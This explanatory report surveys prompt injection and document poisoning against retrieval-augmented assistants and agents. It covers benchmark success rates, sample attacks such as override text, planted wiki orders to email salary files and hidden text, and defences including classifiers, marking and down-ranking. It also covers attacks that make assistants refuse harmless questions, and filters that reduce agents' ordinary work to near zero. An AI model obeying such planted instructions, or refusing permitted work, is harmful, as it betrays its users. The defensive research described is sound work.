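Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, added the missing reranker and got a less alarming result. They studied sellers who insert text into a product description so that a shopping assistant will recommend the product. Earlier papers had reported success rates of up to about 80%, but in experiments that always gave the model the altered description directly.

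The test system searched a catalogue of Amazon products and passed the ten best matches to a reranker, the language model Qwen3-8B. The reranker passed five products to a shopping assistant, which used the same model and recommended three. The researchers ran the system on 200 queries with a keyword retriever and 200 with an embedding retriever. For each query, they altered the product that had originally ranked tenth after reranking and so would not have reached the assistant. They repeated the experiment with products that had ranked sixth.

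The experiments used seven attacks. One appended a fixed instruction for the target model to disregard its task and treat the product as the best match. Three used a language model to write and revise persuasive passages. The other three used full access to the target model's internal workings to search for token strings that would push it towards the desired output.

The table shows results for products that started in tenth place, averaged over the two retrievers. The "fixed list" column gives the success rate when the altered product was certain to reach the reranker, and the last column gives the rate for the whole system.

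| Attack | Retrieved | Among the five passed on | Recommended, fixed list | Recommended, whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override text | 59% | 21% | 44% | 15% |
| Model-written, in the style of reasoning | 95% | 68% | 50% | 54% |
| Model-written, in the style of a review | 92% | 61% | 55% | 47% |
| Model-written, revised by trial and error | 88% | 43% | 57% | 40% |
| Optimised token strings (average of three) | 75% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

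On average, about a fifth of the altered products no longer came up in the search. Products with the override text dropped out most often, because it added words unrelated to the product. The stage figures imply that 59% of these products came up in the search. Only 35% of those got past the reranker, compared with 69% when the list was fixed. Of the override products that got past both stages, 72% were recommended.

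The reasoning-style text did better in the whole system than with a fixed list because it mentioned the customer's query several times, and the retriever ranked it higher for the overlap. The optimised strings did badly in both settings. They succeeded only about 2% of the time even with a fixed list, so retrieval explains little of their weakness, although Yin and colleagues describe them as failing before they reach the assistant.

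A reranker that is a language model can also help the attacker, because it may accept the planted text's claims or follow its instructions. When Yin and colleagues kept the search results fixed and added only the reranker, the attack's average success rate rose by 16.5 percentage points. Passing on five products instead of ten lowered it by 4.6 points. The reranker favoured an altered product near the end of its input, while the assistant favoured one near the beginning.

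### A guard trained on the same attacks

Yin and colleagues then tested guards, small models that read each document and flag suspected attacks. Three ready-made guards gave inconsistent protection. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 reliably detected the override text but missed nearly all of the reasoning-style and review-style passages, which were the two most effective attacks.

The researchers retrained Prompt Guard on altered and unaltered products from 104 queries. Its F1 score averaged 96.9% on new queries with equal numbers of altered and unaltered products. F1 combines the share of attacks that a guard detects with the share of its alarms that are correct. With about nine unaltered products for every altered one, the score fell to 81.2%, and about 29% of the alarms were false.

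The arithmetic behind that drop matters for a wiki because the rarer malicious pages are, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If ten of 100 documents are malicious, a guard that catches all ten and wrongly flags four of the other 90 will raise 14 alarms, 29% of them false. If only one of 10,000 pages is malicious, the same guard will raise about 440 false alarms and one correct one.

The new queries also contained the same seven kinds of attack as the training data. The result shows that the guard learned to recognize those kinds, but not whether it would catch a new kind of attack or text that a seller had first tested against it.

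### Why the two studies differ

Chang and colleagues report that planted text is almost certain to be retrieved, while Yin and colleagues report that the search filters out a fifth of attacks and that most crude attacks never reach the assistant. Much of the disagreement arises because the two studies assume different kinds of attackers.

In the first study, the attacker has access to the embedding model and writes a new item optimised for retrieval. In the second, the seller edits the text of a product that already ranks reasonably well. Most of the attack methods there were designed to influence the assistant's answer rather than the search results, so an edit can easily make the product less relevant. The seller also has a different aim, which is to get a recommendation. Persuasive text that fits the subject can achieve that, whereas an order to steal files is unrelated to almost any question.

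Both studies found that an instruction unrelated to the question ranks badly and that text echoing the question ranks well. Neither tested the optimised prefix against a reranker, which might or might not discard a page that opens with an odd string of words. The contractor's guide is fluent and on topic, so it is closer to the model-written passages, which got through the whole system 40% to 54% of the time.

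### How often current models obey

Tests of whether a model obeys malicious text start after retrieval, with the text already in the model's input. Developers and security firms now publish results from these tests for most major models. They usually count an attack as successful if the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

The security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic, and government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States developed one widely quoted benchmark together, according to TechFeed. It has 1,130 attacks and 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the July results from Anthropic's system card, the document on capabilities and safety that accompanies a model. Against Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker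 with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the figures were 0.5% and 5.5%. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, almost the same as for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic helped build that benchmark, so results from a party that does not sell the models are useful. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes such results and keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon did best on prompt injection, with Anthropic's models close behind. Injections succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, 94.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a figure of 64.7% for another open model, Kimi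 K3.1 Pro.

The benchmark closest to office work is PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which inserts attacks that the firm has seen in its security research into professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases across the first 21 models, ranging from 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5. PromptArmor advertises the benchmark as having the highest attack success rates on leading models, so it had reason to choose cases in which attacks were likely to succeed.

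| Model | Gray Swan's tests, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 50.0% |

The Gray Swan figures for Opus 5 and Sol come from the July system card and the others from the later tracker, so small differences within that column mean little. The two columns use different tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts, but the five models fall in roughly the same order in both, with a wide gap between the best and the worst. A company's choice of model therefore makes a large difference to the third factor in the chain. The size of that factor is less certain, since Opus 5 looks five times as vulnerable in one test as in the other.

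Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports an extreme case from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the same model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

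Safeguards have helped more in tests of Anthropic's browser agent, which faced an attacker program that combines many known techniques. With Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, by July the rate for Opus 5 was zero across 129 browser scenarios. If those were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

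### Repeated attempts

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeed 4.7% of the time at the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. Evidently some tasks resist almost every attack while others fail within a few attempts, so the average success rate for a single attempt is a poor guide to the risk in a company's weakest task.

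In a shared wiki, the contractor can leave his page in place while colleagues ask questions, and he can reword the planted paragraph whenever it fails. Benchmarks that allow 15 attempts so reflect his situation better than those that allow one, although he could make far more than 15 edits before anyone looked at the page history.

Low attack success rates on a fixed set of attacks can also go out of date. Anthropic dropped an older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had almost stopped failing it, according to TechFeed. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the same problem with commonly used robustness tests. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, warned in iAfrica's report that attackers have moved on to long passages resembling program code, which models mistake for real instructions.

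### Marking retrieved text as data

Developers have two main ways to lower the obedience rate without removing any text. One is to mark the retrieved text, either by putting a label at each end of a passage or by changing the passage throughout, for instance by inserting a special character between the words. The developer then instructs the model to treat marked text as information and never as a command. A mark that runs through the whole passage is harder to forge than a label at each end, because an attacker can write a false end label and put his order after it.

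Microsoft calls its version of marking spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among the company's defences. Hines and colleagues introduced the technique in 2024 and reported that it cut attack success from more than 50% to below 2% on the GPT models of the time. Those models and attacks are now old. ReLeak got past the protections around Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2026, though the published accounts do not separate the effect of marking from that of the other defences.

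Marking also causes a problem specific to knowledge bases. The software would give the finance department's page and the contractor's guide the same mark, since both are retrieved text. A strict rule against obeying commands in marked text would then also stop the agent from following the official procedure. Marking text by author instead would require reliable provenance.

### Training models to rank instructions

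The other approach is to train the model to rank instructions by source. The developer's instructions usually come first, then the user's, and then text from tools and documents. Trainers give the model examples in which a document contradicts the user and reward it for carrying out the user's request. They also need examples in which the document's instructions help with the user's request, or the model may learn to reject every procedure it reads. David C's objection still applies, because the model has only learned a tendency to follow the ranking.

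*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Sol, a recent model, on tests of this ranking. The model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the attacker types the prompt, and 97.13% of indirect ones. That is 1 failure per 10,000 direct attacks and 287 per 10,000 indirect ones. The article is a second-hand account and gives no comparison with a model without this training, so it does not show how much the training helped.

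Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and retrained the model separately on each tool's successful attacks. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection was more vulnerable to new attacks. At its worst, it was taken over in 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller collection.

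The gap could partly be chance, since there were only 40 tasks, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model learned little from thousands of examples. Their own system, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether it serves the user's request.

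After retraining, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks, succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The retrained agent completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training, so it did not become more secure by refusing to work. For a wiki, checking whether each action serves the user's request has an advantage over suspecting imperative sentences, because the result does not depend on how the page is worded. If a user asks the agent to file a claim, attaching receipts serves that request and sending out the salary file does not.

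OpenAI follows a similar plan on a larger scale. It trained GPT-Red, an automated attacker, through repeated contests with the models it attacks, and uses it to find weaknesses before release. Only the developer can give a closed model this kind of training, so Chang and colleagues left such defences out of their study. No one has therefore measured how well their optimised emails work against a model trained this way.

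### What a company wiki would change

None of these experiments used a working company wiki. The Enron archive contains real emails, but they are old, come from one firm and include no page histories or official procedures. A wiki has outdated versions, near-copies of the same guide and many harmless commands. The near-copies may compete with a planted page and keep it out of the top-k. The harmless commands could make a planted order less conspicuous to both the model and a guard.

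Broader permissions could raise or lower the risk from a planted page. A search limited to what the user may read includes fewer genuine pages, so a planted page that is open to everyone might rank higher for a new employee than for a director. But the director's agent can do more damage if it obeys the page. Neither retrieval study varied the reader's permissions. In the email tests, the agent could use every tool without asking, so those tests give little information about the fourth factor, the chance that the software permits the action.

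The largest gap in these experiments is ordinary edits. Chang and colleagues planted new items, and Yin and colleagues altered products that had fallen below the cutoff, but an employee with editing rights can add a paragraph to the page that already ranks first. If the paragraph is short and ends up in the same chunk as the useful text, P(R) and P(K | R) could stay close to their values for the genuine page without any optimisation. Measuring this would take a wiki with a normal stream of edits, a few of them malicious, and a count of how many of each kind the agent retrieved and obeyed.

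## Lowering the rank of text that reads like an instruction

A company relies less on the model's resistance to planted orders if the search keeps those orders out of the prompt. The simplest filter is a list of phrases and patterns that planted orders often contain. The software compares each chunk with the list and gives it an instruction score p between 0 and 1. If the score is high, the software can block the chunk, strip out the suspect line, or down-rank the chunk by subtracting a penalty from its similarity to the question, s:

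s′ = s − λp

The search then picks the top k chunks by s′ instead of s. The company chooses λ (lambda), the weight of the penalty. The instruction score has no effect when λ = 0, while a very large λ makes the search return the chunks that look least like instructions, almost regardless of the question.

### How rules produce a score

*Small-Rule Guardrails for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents two small JavaScript packages of this kind. The first, prompt-injection-shield, checks text for patterns such as passages made to look like the developer's instructions, attempts to direct the agent's tools, and URLs that might leak data. It reports the matching line and rule, so a developer can remove the line or discard the text. The second, vector-poison-score, rates chunks for excessive length, requests for secrets, clusters of suspicious links and unexpected changes of language in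 technical documents. Katta, who wrote the packages, recommends in *I Got Burned by Prompt Injection in Production* running vector-poison-score between the retriever and the reranker. The example code skips any chunk that scores 0.5 or more.

Such rules need almost no compute, and a developer can read them, see why a page matched and correct a bad rule. It is unknown how well these particular rules work. The paper presents them as an inspectable baseline and explicitly makes no claim of a large-scale benchmark evaluation. The title of Katta's article says the packages stopped an attack, but the article gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

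A prompt-scanning package on Bioconductor, a repository of software for the R programming language, scores text by adding 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 1.0 for each matching rule, depending on the rule's severity, according to its manual. A sum tends to rise with length, so a long runbook (step-by-step instructions for operating or repairing a system) could score higher than a short malicious note. Counting only the most severe match avoids this, but then five weak matches count no more than one. Averaging over all sentences would let an attacker lower the score by surrounding one instruction with harmless text.

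### Blocking, stripping and down-ranking

Blocking has the clearest effect because the model never receives the chunk. The software can also log the event for someone to investigate. But a false alarm removes a genuine page completely, even if no other page answers the question.

Stripping out instruction-like text keeps the rest of the page, which is useful when someone has added one bad paragraph to a sound guide. It works only if the rules find the whole malicious instruction. Removing a legitimate line by mistake can also do more harm than losing the page would. If a runbook tells staff to stop the database before copying it and the filter removes that line, the agent would present the remaining steps as complete, and the reader would have no reason to suspect that one was missing.

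Down-ranking is milder than removal because a genuine page with a high instruction score stays available if it matches the question much better than anything else, but so does a planted page. Mistakes are also harder to notice. No error message appears when a page slips from third place to fourth, and its author may never learn that the agent has stopped using it.

The penalty has to apply to the last ranking before the software assembles the prompt. If the software subtracts it from the retriever's score and a reranker then rescores the candidates, the reranker can move the penalized page back into the top-k.

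### An example with five pages

The numbers in this example are invented. An employee asks a question, the search finds five pages, and the three highest-ranked go to the model (k = 3). The instruction scores could come from severities like those in the Bioconductor manual. For example, the planted page's 0.90 could be the sum of one match worth 0.6 and another worth 0.3.

| Page | s (λ = 0) | p | s′ at λ = 0.1 | s′ at λ = 0.15 | s′ at λ = 0.2 |
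|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.705 | 0.66 |
| Policy page | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.805 | 0.80 |
| Genuine how-to | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.695 | 0.66 |
| FAQ | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.710 | 0.70 |
| Old page | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.685 | 0.68 |
| Top three | planted, policy, how-to | | policy, planted, how-to | policy, FAQ, planted | policy, FAQ, old page |

At λ = 0.1, the planted page stays in the top three. At λ = 0.2, it drops out, but so does the how-to, and the model receives an out-of-date page instead. The result at λ = 0.15 is the worst of the three, because the filter removes the genuine instructions and keeps the planted ones.

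No other value of λ does better. A page with scores s and p falls below a rival with scores c and r, where p is greater than r, once

λ > (s − c) / (p − r)

The planted page falls below the how-to only when λ exceeds 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. By then the FAQ (at λ = 0.12) and the old page (at about 0.17) have overtaken the how-to, and the policy page ranked above it from the start. The how-to therefore drops out of the top three before it can outrank the planted page.

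Blocking every page with p above 0.8 would remove the planted page, let the FAQ take its place and leave the how-to untouched. Down-ranking fails here because it combines the instruction score with similarity, and the planted page starts with the highest similarity.

If the contractor rewords the page so that its instruction score falls to 0.30, the page scores 0.78 at λ = 0.2 and ranks second, while the how-to is still missing from the top three. Removing the reworded page would take a λ above 1. A smaller rewording would also defeat down-ranking, because at λ = 0.2 any instruction score below 0.80 keeps the page in the top three. Blocking fails as well, since any threshold low enough to block the page at 0.30 also blocks the how-to at 0.70.

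### Genuine instructions in a wiki

The how-to in the example is an ordinary wiki page, since much of a wiki consists of procedures for employees to follow. A strict filter could remove much of this text. *VIGIL* (2026) gives a language model a list of rules for cleaning up tool descriptions, the short texts that explain to an agent what a tool does. The model must delete every sentence that contains a word such as "must" or "should", an imperative, a recommendation, a prohibition, a warning, an error message, a claim that something is locked or unavailable, or a sequence of steps. A tool description can still be useful after this because it mainly has to state facts about the tool and its parameters, but a runbook could not. A line telling staff to restart the mail service after a certain error, but never during a backup, would match at least three of the rules.

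*AgentDyn* (2026) tested nine defences on tasks that require the agent to follow helpful instructions from third parties. ProtectAI and PIGuard, which filter text with trained classifiers, had trouble distinguishing those instructions from malicious ones, and the agent's success at its ordinary tasks fell to near zero. A phrase list has even less information than a trained classifier for distinguishing a helpful instruction from a malicious one when both use the same words.

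More capable scorers can tell some genuine commands from planted ones. In *PARSE*, Pai (2026) told a language model which field a document came from and had it rate each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be an injection. The documents were the openings of real company filings, US federal regulations, medical and computer science abstracts, and reports on software failures. Genuine sentences averaged 0.019 overall and 0.022 when they contained "shall", "must" or "requires", while planted sentences averaged 0.406. A list of standard professional phrases, meant to keep harmless sentences' scores low, made little difference because it matched only 4.4% of the genuine sentences.

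With these averages and λ = 0.2, a planted sentence would lower its chunk's score by about 0.08, compared with about 0.004 for a genuine obligation. That would be a much better trade-off than in the five-page example. But only 42.2% of the planted sentences reached 0.6, Pai's threshold for high risk, so many would receive a far smaller penalty. A language model generated the attacks without information about the defence. The averages cover only 84 of the 122 documents because the sentence records for the others could not be matched. Regulations and financial filings contain obligations but few step-by-step procedures, so runbooks would be a harder test.

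Pai used the scores to rewrite suspicious sentences rather than to lower a page's rank. The agent followed the planted instruction in 15.6% of tasks, down from 25.4%, but the difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's seven comparisons.

### Whom a sentence addresses

A filter could check whom a sentence addresses and whether its author has the authority to give the instruction, rather than look for imperatives. The finance department's instruction to attach receipts is meant for employees, and finance is entitled to give it. The contractor's paragraph is meant for the employee's agent rather than for her, and he has no authority over the payroll folder.

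Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025), in *CommandSans*, built a detector around the first half of that question. In one of their training examples, an email asks its recipient to post an application and make a payment, then orders an email assistant to forward bank statements. Only the order to the assistant counts as an instruction.

A phrase list can approximate this distinction. In a book for practitioners, Nakrani suggests searching for text that is addressed to "the assistant", is presented as a system note or includes the names of the agent's tools. High-scoring documents from untrusted sources would wait for review before being indexed. Nakrani treats the scan as a probabilistic signal that makes crude poisoning harder, and for stronger protection relies on limiting what each user can retrieve.

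These rules don't flag most procedures, but they still cause false alarms. A company's policy on AI assistants mentions assistants throughout. A security training page may quote a malicious instruction as an example. Some legitimate text is meant for agents, such as a note on an old page telling them to take travel rates from the new one.

Attackers can also leave out any mention of an AI system. The ReLeak attacks on Copilot phrased their instructions as a routine business requirement. Das and colleagues invited experts to get a malicious email past their detector, and the one submission of 360 that succeeded presented the order as a third party's compliance rules. That rate suggests evasion is difficult, though an attacker needs only one wording that works. A published phrase list is easier to evade than a trained detector whose weights are secret, because the attacker can check a page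 against the list before uploading it.

Distinguishing text meant for employees from text meant for agents also fails when the agent acts for the employee. If the clerk asks her agent to file a travel claim, it has to carry out steps written for her. The contractor could write his order in the same style, as one more step telling the clerk to email the salary file to the auditor. A rule that looks for text aimed at AI systems would pass both the genuine steps and his order.

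Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, propose comparing the text with the instruction that takes priority over it, which for a retrieved page is the user's request. They sort text into three groups:

- aligned instructions, which are consistent with the request
- misaligned instructions, which try to override it
- text without relevant instructions

As with PIPETTE's check before each action, the result depends on the user's request. An order to email the salary file is misaligned with filing a travel claim, but it could be aligned with a payroll manager's request for help with the annual audit. An instruction score computed once, when the page enters the index, cannot take the request into account. The software would have to score each pair of question and chunk separately while the user waits. To judge authority, it would also need provenance information, because the wording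 doesn't establish who wrote the sentence.

Rules about hidden text avoid much of this difficulty. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) studies instructions concealed in invisible or off-screen text, image descriptions, labels for screen readers and lookalike characters. Cleaning up the page's code and characters made models follow the planted instructions less often, but the paper warns that it may also make a search miss relevant material. An image description, for instance, may be the only text version of a diagram. Employees rarely have a good reason to write a procedure in invisible characters, so a rule against them should cause few false alarms in a wiki, though it would not catch a visible paragraph like the contractor's.

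### A test on scientific abstracts

Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *SearchInject*, measured how well a filter can keep planted pages out of the prompt. They used 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 test queries, each a scientific claim to check. For every query they made four planted pages, each containing an order for the model:

- a page with the query's main words repeated in its title and first sentence
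- a page that opened with a summary written for the query
- a near-copy of a relevant abstract with the order added at the end
- a page with the query's words hidden in its metadata

The filter gives each candidate a risk score based on its relevance, its resemblance to an instruction, and signs of search spam such as repeated words and copied passages. To block risky candidates and replace them with lower-ranked ones, the software works down a list of 100, skips any that score above a fixed threshold, and keeps the others in their original order until it has ten.

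| Search method | Planted page in top ten, no filter | Planted page in top ten, with filter | Ranking quality without attacks, no filter | Ranking quality without attacks, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.660 | 0.658 |
| Mixture of the two | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.461 | 0.459 |
| Latent semantic analysis | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.300 | 0.299 |

Latent semantic analysis is an older method of comparing texts by meaning, and the study did not include modern embedding models. Ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1 and higher when relevant documents are near the top, hardly changed. The filter wrongly excluded between 0.59% and 0.65% of clean candidates, slightly above the 0.5% limit that the researchers had used to set the threshold. If each of ten retrieved clean pages independently had a 0.62% chance of exclusion, about 6% of questions would lose at least one of them.

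A filter that treats commands as suspicious would probably lose more legitimate text in a company wiki than in a collection of scientific abstracts, which rarely tell their readers to do anything.

Averaged over the three search methods, the planted page reached the top ten in about 90% of cases without a filter, 42% with the instruction score alone and 15% with the combined score. Using the signs of spam alone reduced this to 14%, but lowered ranking quality by 0.11. These settings had different false-alarm rates, so the results don't isolate each signal's contribution. Still, a fluent guide on the right subject might show few signs of spam, so the filter would depend more on the instruction score.

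The results also depended on how the instructions were worded. With the mixed search, instructions phrased like ordinary questions about a text's sentiment still reached the top ten half the time after filtering, and conversational requests did so 48% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues also gave the retrieved pages to two small language models in 104 cases. The filter removed the planted page in 83 of them. But the researchers could not confirm that either model had followed a planted instruction even without the filter, so the experiment does not show how many successful attacks the filter would prevent. They settled on the planted pages before the final test, and no attacker adapted the pages to the filter. Other researchers cannot replay the experiment because the original records and the trained filter are not available.

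### Evidence on down-ranking itself

The same study compared blocking with two forms of down-ranking. "Continuous reranking" cut exposure to 8.3% with the mixed search, but lowered ranking quality by 0.062, more than forty times the loss from blocking. It barely worked with keyword search, leaving the planted page in the top ten 87.8% of the time. A "two-stage penalty" gave almost the same exposure as blocking, but lowered ranking quality more.

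Zhou and colleagues do not explain why continuous reranking depended so much on the search method. One possible reason is that the penalty has to exceed a planted page's lead in score over its rivals, and that lead varies by search method. If so, a company that changed its search software would have to choose λ again. The comparison between down-ranking and blocking is only suggestive, because the policies were not matched for false alarms, but it gives no reason to prefer down-ranking.

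No published study appears to have tested down-ranking of instruction-like text on company documents. *RAGuard* trains a retriever to rank poisoned passages lower, but its tests use public question sets. A company could measure how often down-ranking hides genuine procedures in its own wiki, without planting poisoned pages. It would score its existing pages, replay a month of real questions at several values of λ, and count the genuine procedures that drop out of the top-k.

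Public web search already uses lower ranking as a punishment. Search Engine Land's *Prompt injection added to Bing Webmaster Guidelines* quotes a Bing rule under which a site that attempts prompt injection can lose rank or disappear from the results. Search Engine Journal reports that a later rewrite expanded the rule into a full section, which also covers attempts to interfere with Copilot. Bing penalizes the whole website, so its owner stands to lose visitors. Lowering the rank of a single wiki page is a weaker deterrent, because the contractor loses little and can write another page.

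### When few genuine pages compete

Down-ranking removes a page from the top results only if enough other pages overtake it. Chang and colleagues found that planted text reached the top results more easily when few genuine documents matched the question well. Down-ranking is also less effective for those questions.

Suppose the five-page example lacked the FAQ and the old page, and the next-best match was a canteen menu with similarity 0.48 and instruction score 0. At λ = 0.2 the planted page would still score 0.66 and stay in the top three. Removing it would take a λ above 0.36/0.90 = 0.4, more than twice the value that was enough before (about 0.18). The model would then receive the canteen menu instead.

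The company normally sets one λ for all questions. A value high enough to protect a subject with two genuine pages would push how-to guides far down the list on subjects with many genuine pages. And if the search returns only three chunks, perhaps because the user's permissions exclude the rest, the planted page reaches the model whatever the value of λ. A minimum score would prevent this by leaving a place empty when no remaining chunk scores high enough. But the software would then be blocking chunks, and it could again remove the only genuine page that answers the question.

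### False statements

A phrase filter has no effect on the version of the contractor's guide that directs claims to a false web form. If that page had a similarity of 0.84 and an instruction score of 0.10, it would receive the same penalty as the policy page and stay 0.02 ahead of it at every λ. Down-ranking could even help the contractor, because at λ = 0.2 the genuine how-to falls out of the top three, and it may be the only page that names the correct form.

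A small laboratory test produced a similar result. daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems* reports that false documents written to sound authoritative succeeded 95% of the time. Cleaning documents before indexing made no difference because the false ones contained no suspicious commands, but a check for unusual embedding vectors lowered the rate to 20%. The store held only five documents. In a forum discussion also titled *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, the test's author acknowledges that this is a best case for the attacker, so neither percentage is a good guide to a wiki with thousands of pages.

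## Tests of trained detectors and of removing suspect text

A phrase list contains only the rules its author thought of. Researchers have tried to improve on it by training software on examples of malicious text, removing suspect sentences from retrieved pages, and comparing the documents a search returns. Published detection rates are often above 90%, but they depend heavily on how the researchers made the planted texts and mean little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless texts the detector flags.

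### Classifiers trained on labelled injections

A trained classifier gives each text a score for how likely it is to be an attack, and the software flags every text above a threshold. Developers train the classifier on thousands of texts labelled harmless or malicious, adjusting it until its scores match the labels. Meta's Prompt Guard is one such classifier. Its original version has 86 million parameters, which is very small for a language model, and it scores a text without access to the user's question.

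*Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) presents nokast-secureRAG, a model of about 500 million parameters that processes the question and the retrieved text together. It generates a short explanation and then one of three labels: safe, suspicious or malicious instruction. A larger model generated 5,233 labelled examples for training, and a second large model labelled them again without access to the original labels. The two sets of labels matched on 95% of the examples.

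The table gives results for 659 agreed examples that Rai kept out of the training data. The last column comes from 120 pairs of texts. Both texts in a pair contain the same sentence, which is ordinary documentation in one and an attack in the other. For instance, "Delete all previous output" is harmless in a disk utility's manual but not in a news report. A detector gets credit for a pair only if it labels both texts correctly.

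| Detector | Attacks flagged | False alarms | Both texts of a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase patterns | 68.8% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (general safety filter) | 43.7% | 45.9% | 26.7% |
| Prompt Guard | 90.0% | 69.0% | 9.2% |
| ProtectAI's classifier | 88.8% | 7.0% | 54.2% |
| nokast-secureRAG | 99.4% | 2.6% | 75.0% |

Prompt Guard caught nine in ten attacks but also flagged more than two-thirds of the harmless texts, many of which were documentation and how-to guides. Even a false-positive rate of 2.6% is noticeable in daily use. If each question retrieves five genuine chunks and the errors are independent, the filter would remove at least one of them for about 12% of questions.

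Rai attributes the new model's lead to its use of the question, but a check in the same paper suggests the question plays a smaller role. With the question hidden, the model still caught 98.7% of attacks, and false alarms rose only to 3.8%. Its training is a more likely explanation, because the same generator wrote its training and test examples, and the rival detectors had not been trained on such examples. The same attack templates appeared in both sets, although the test documents were not near-copies of the training documents.

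Rai also tested the model on 300 false passages from PoisonedRAG, the false-fact attack described earlier. It flagged only 0.7% of them, down from 14.3% before training. Rai considers such passages outside the detector's purpose, since they contain no instructions.

These tests count an attack as stopped if the detector flags it, whether or not an assistant would have obeyed it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, measured the assistant's response instead. In their attack, a planted document makes the assistant refuse to answer a harmless question. The table shows how often the attack worked on Natural Questions, a public set of search queries, with and without a filter for prompt injection.

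| What the planted text contains | Llama 3 8B, no filter | Llama 3 8B, filter | GPT-5.2, no filter | GPT-5.2, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit malicious instruction | 74.8% | 12.2% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| An optimised string of characters | 63.7% | 5.8% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| A false answer, with no instruction | 45.6% | 40.1% | 42.8% | 28.7% |

The filter stopped most of the crude attacks on the older model. GPT-5.2 already resisted nearly all the explicit instructions, so the filter added little there. It was much less effective against texts that contained no instructions. Li and colleagues also designed an attack that invents a legal or safety reason for not answering, such as a court order. Across nine models and three question sets, its success rate after filtering was on average 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the best earlier attack's.

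### Harmless texts with suspicious words

A classifier can learn the vocabulary of attacks instead of their meaning. NotInject, a test set released in 2024 with the InjecGuard detector, measures this mistake using 339 harmless texts. Each contains one to three words that are common in injections, such as "ignore". Leading detectors of the time correctly classified only 60% of the texts as harmless.

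A detector that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on NotInject, so the result is useful only alongside a detection rate. The texts are also short and general, unlike the procedures in a wiki. InjecGuard (later renamed PIGuard) was trained specifically to avoid such false alarms, yet it did badly in the AgentDyn tests. Good results on harmless sentences with a few suspicious words evidently do not carry over to documents that an agent is supposed to follow.

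### Cutting text out or choosing what to keep

Some defences remove part of a chunk and pass the rest to the model. DataFilter, which Wang, Chen and colleagues published in 2025, is a language model trained to return a retrieved text without its injected instructions. Such a tool can remove only the attacks it detects.

Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, propose keeping the sentences that bear on the user's question and dropping everything else. Their software first splits the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters, ending at sentence boundaries. It converts the question and each span into vectors and looks for the set of spans with the highest value of

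−½ log(1 − s²) − αV

Here s is the cosine similarity between the question and the average of the chosen spans, and V measures the spread of those spans as their average squared distance from that average. The first term rewards relevance, and the second penalises spans that stray from the common subject. With the researchers' setting of α = 0.4, raising s from 0.6 to 0.8 adds about 0.29 (using natural logarithms), which offsets an increase in V of about 0.72.

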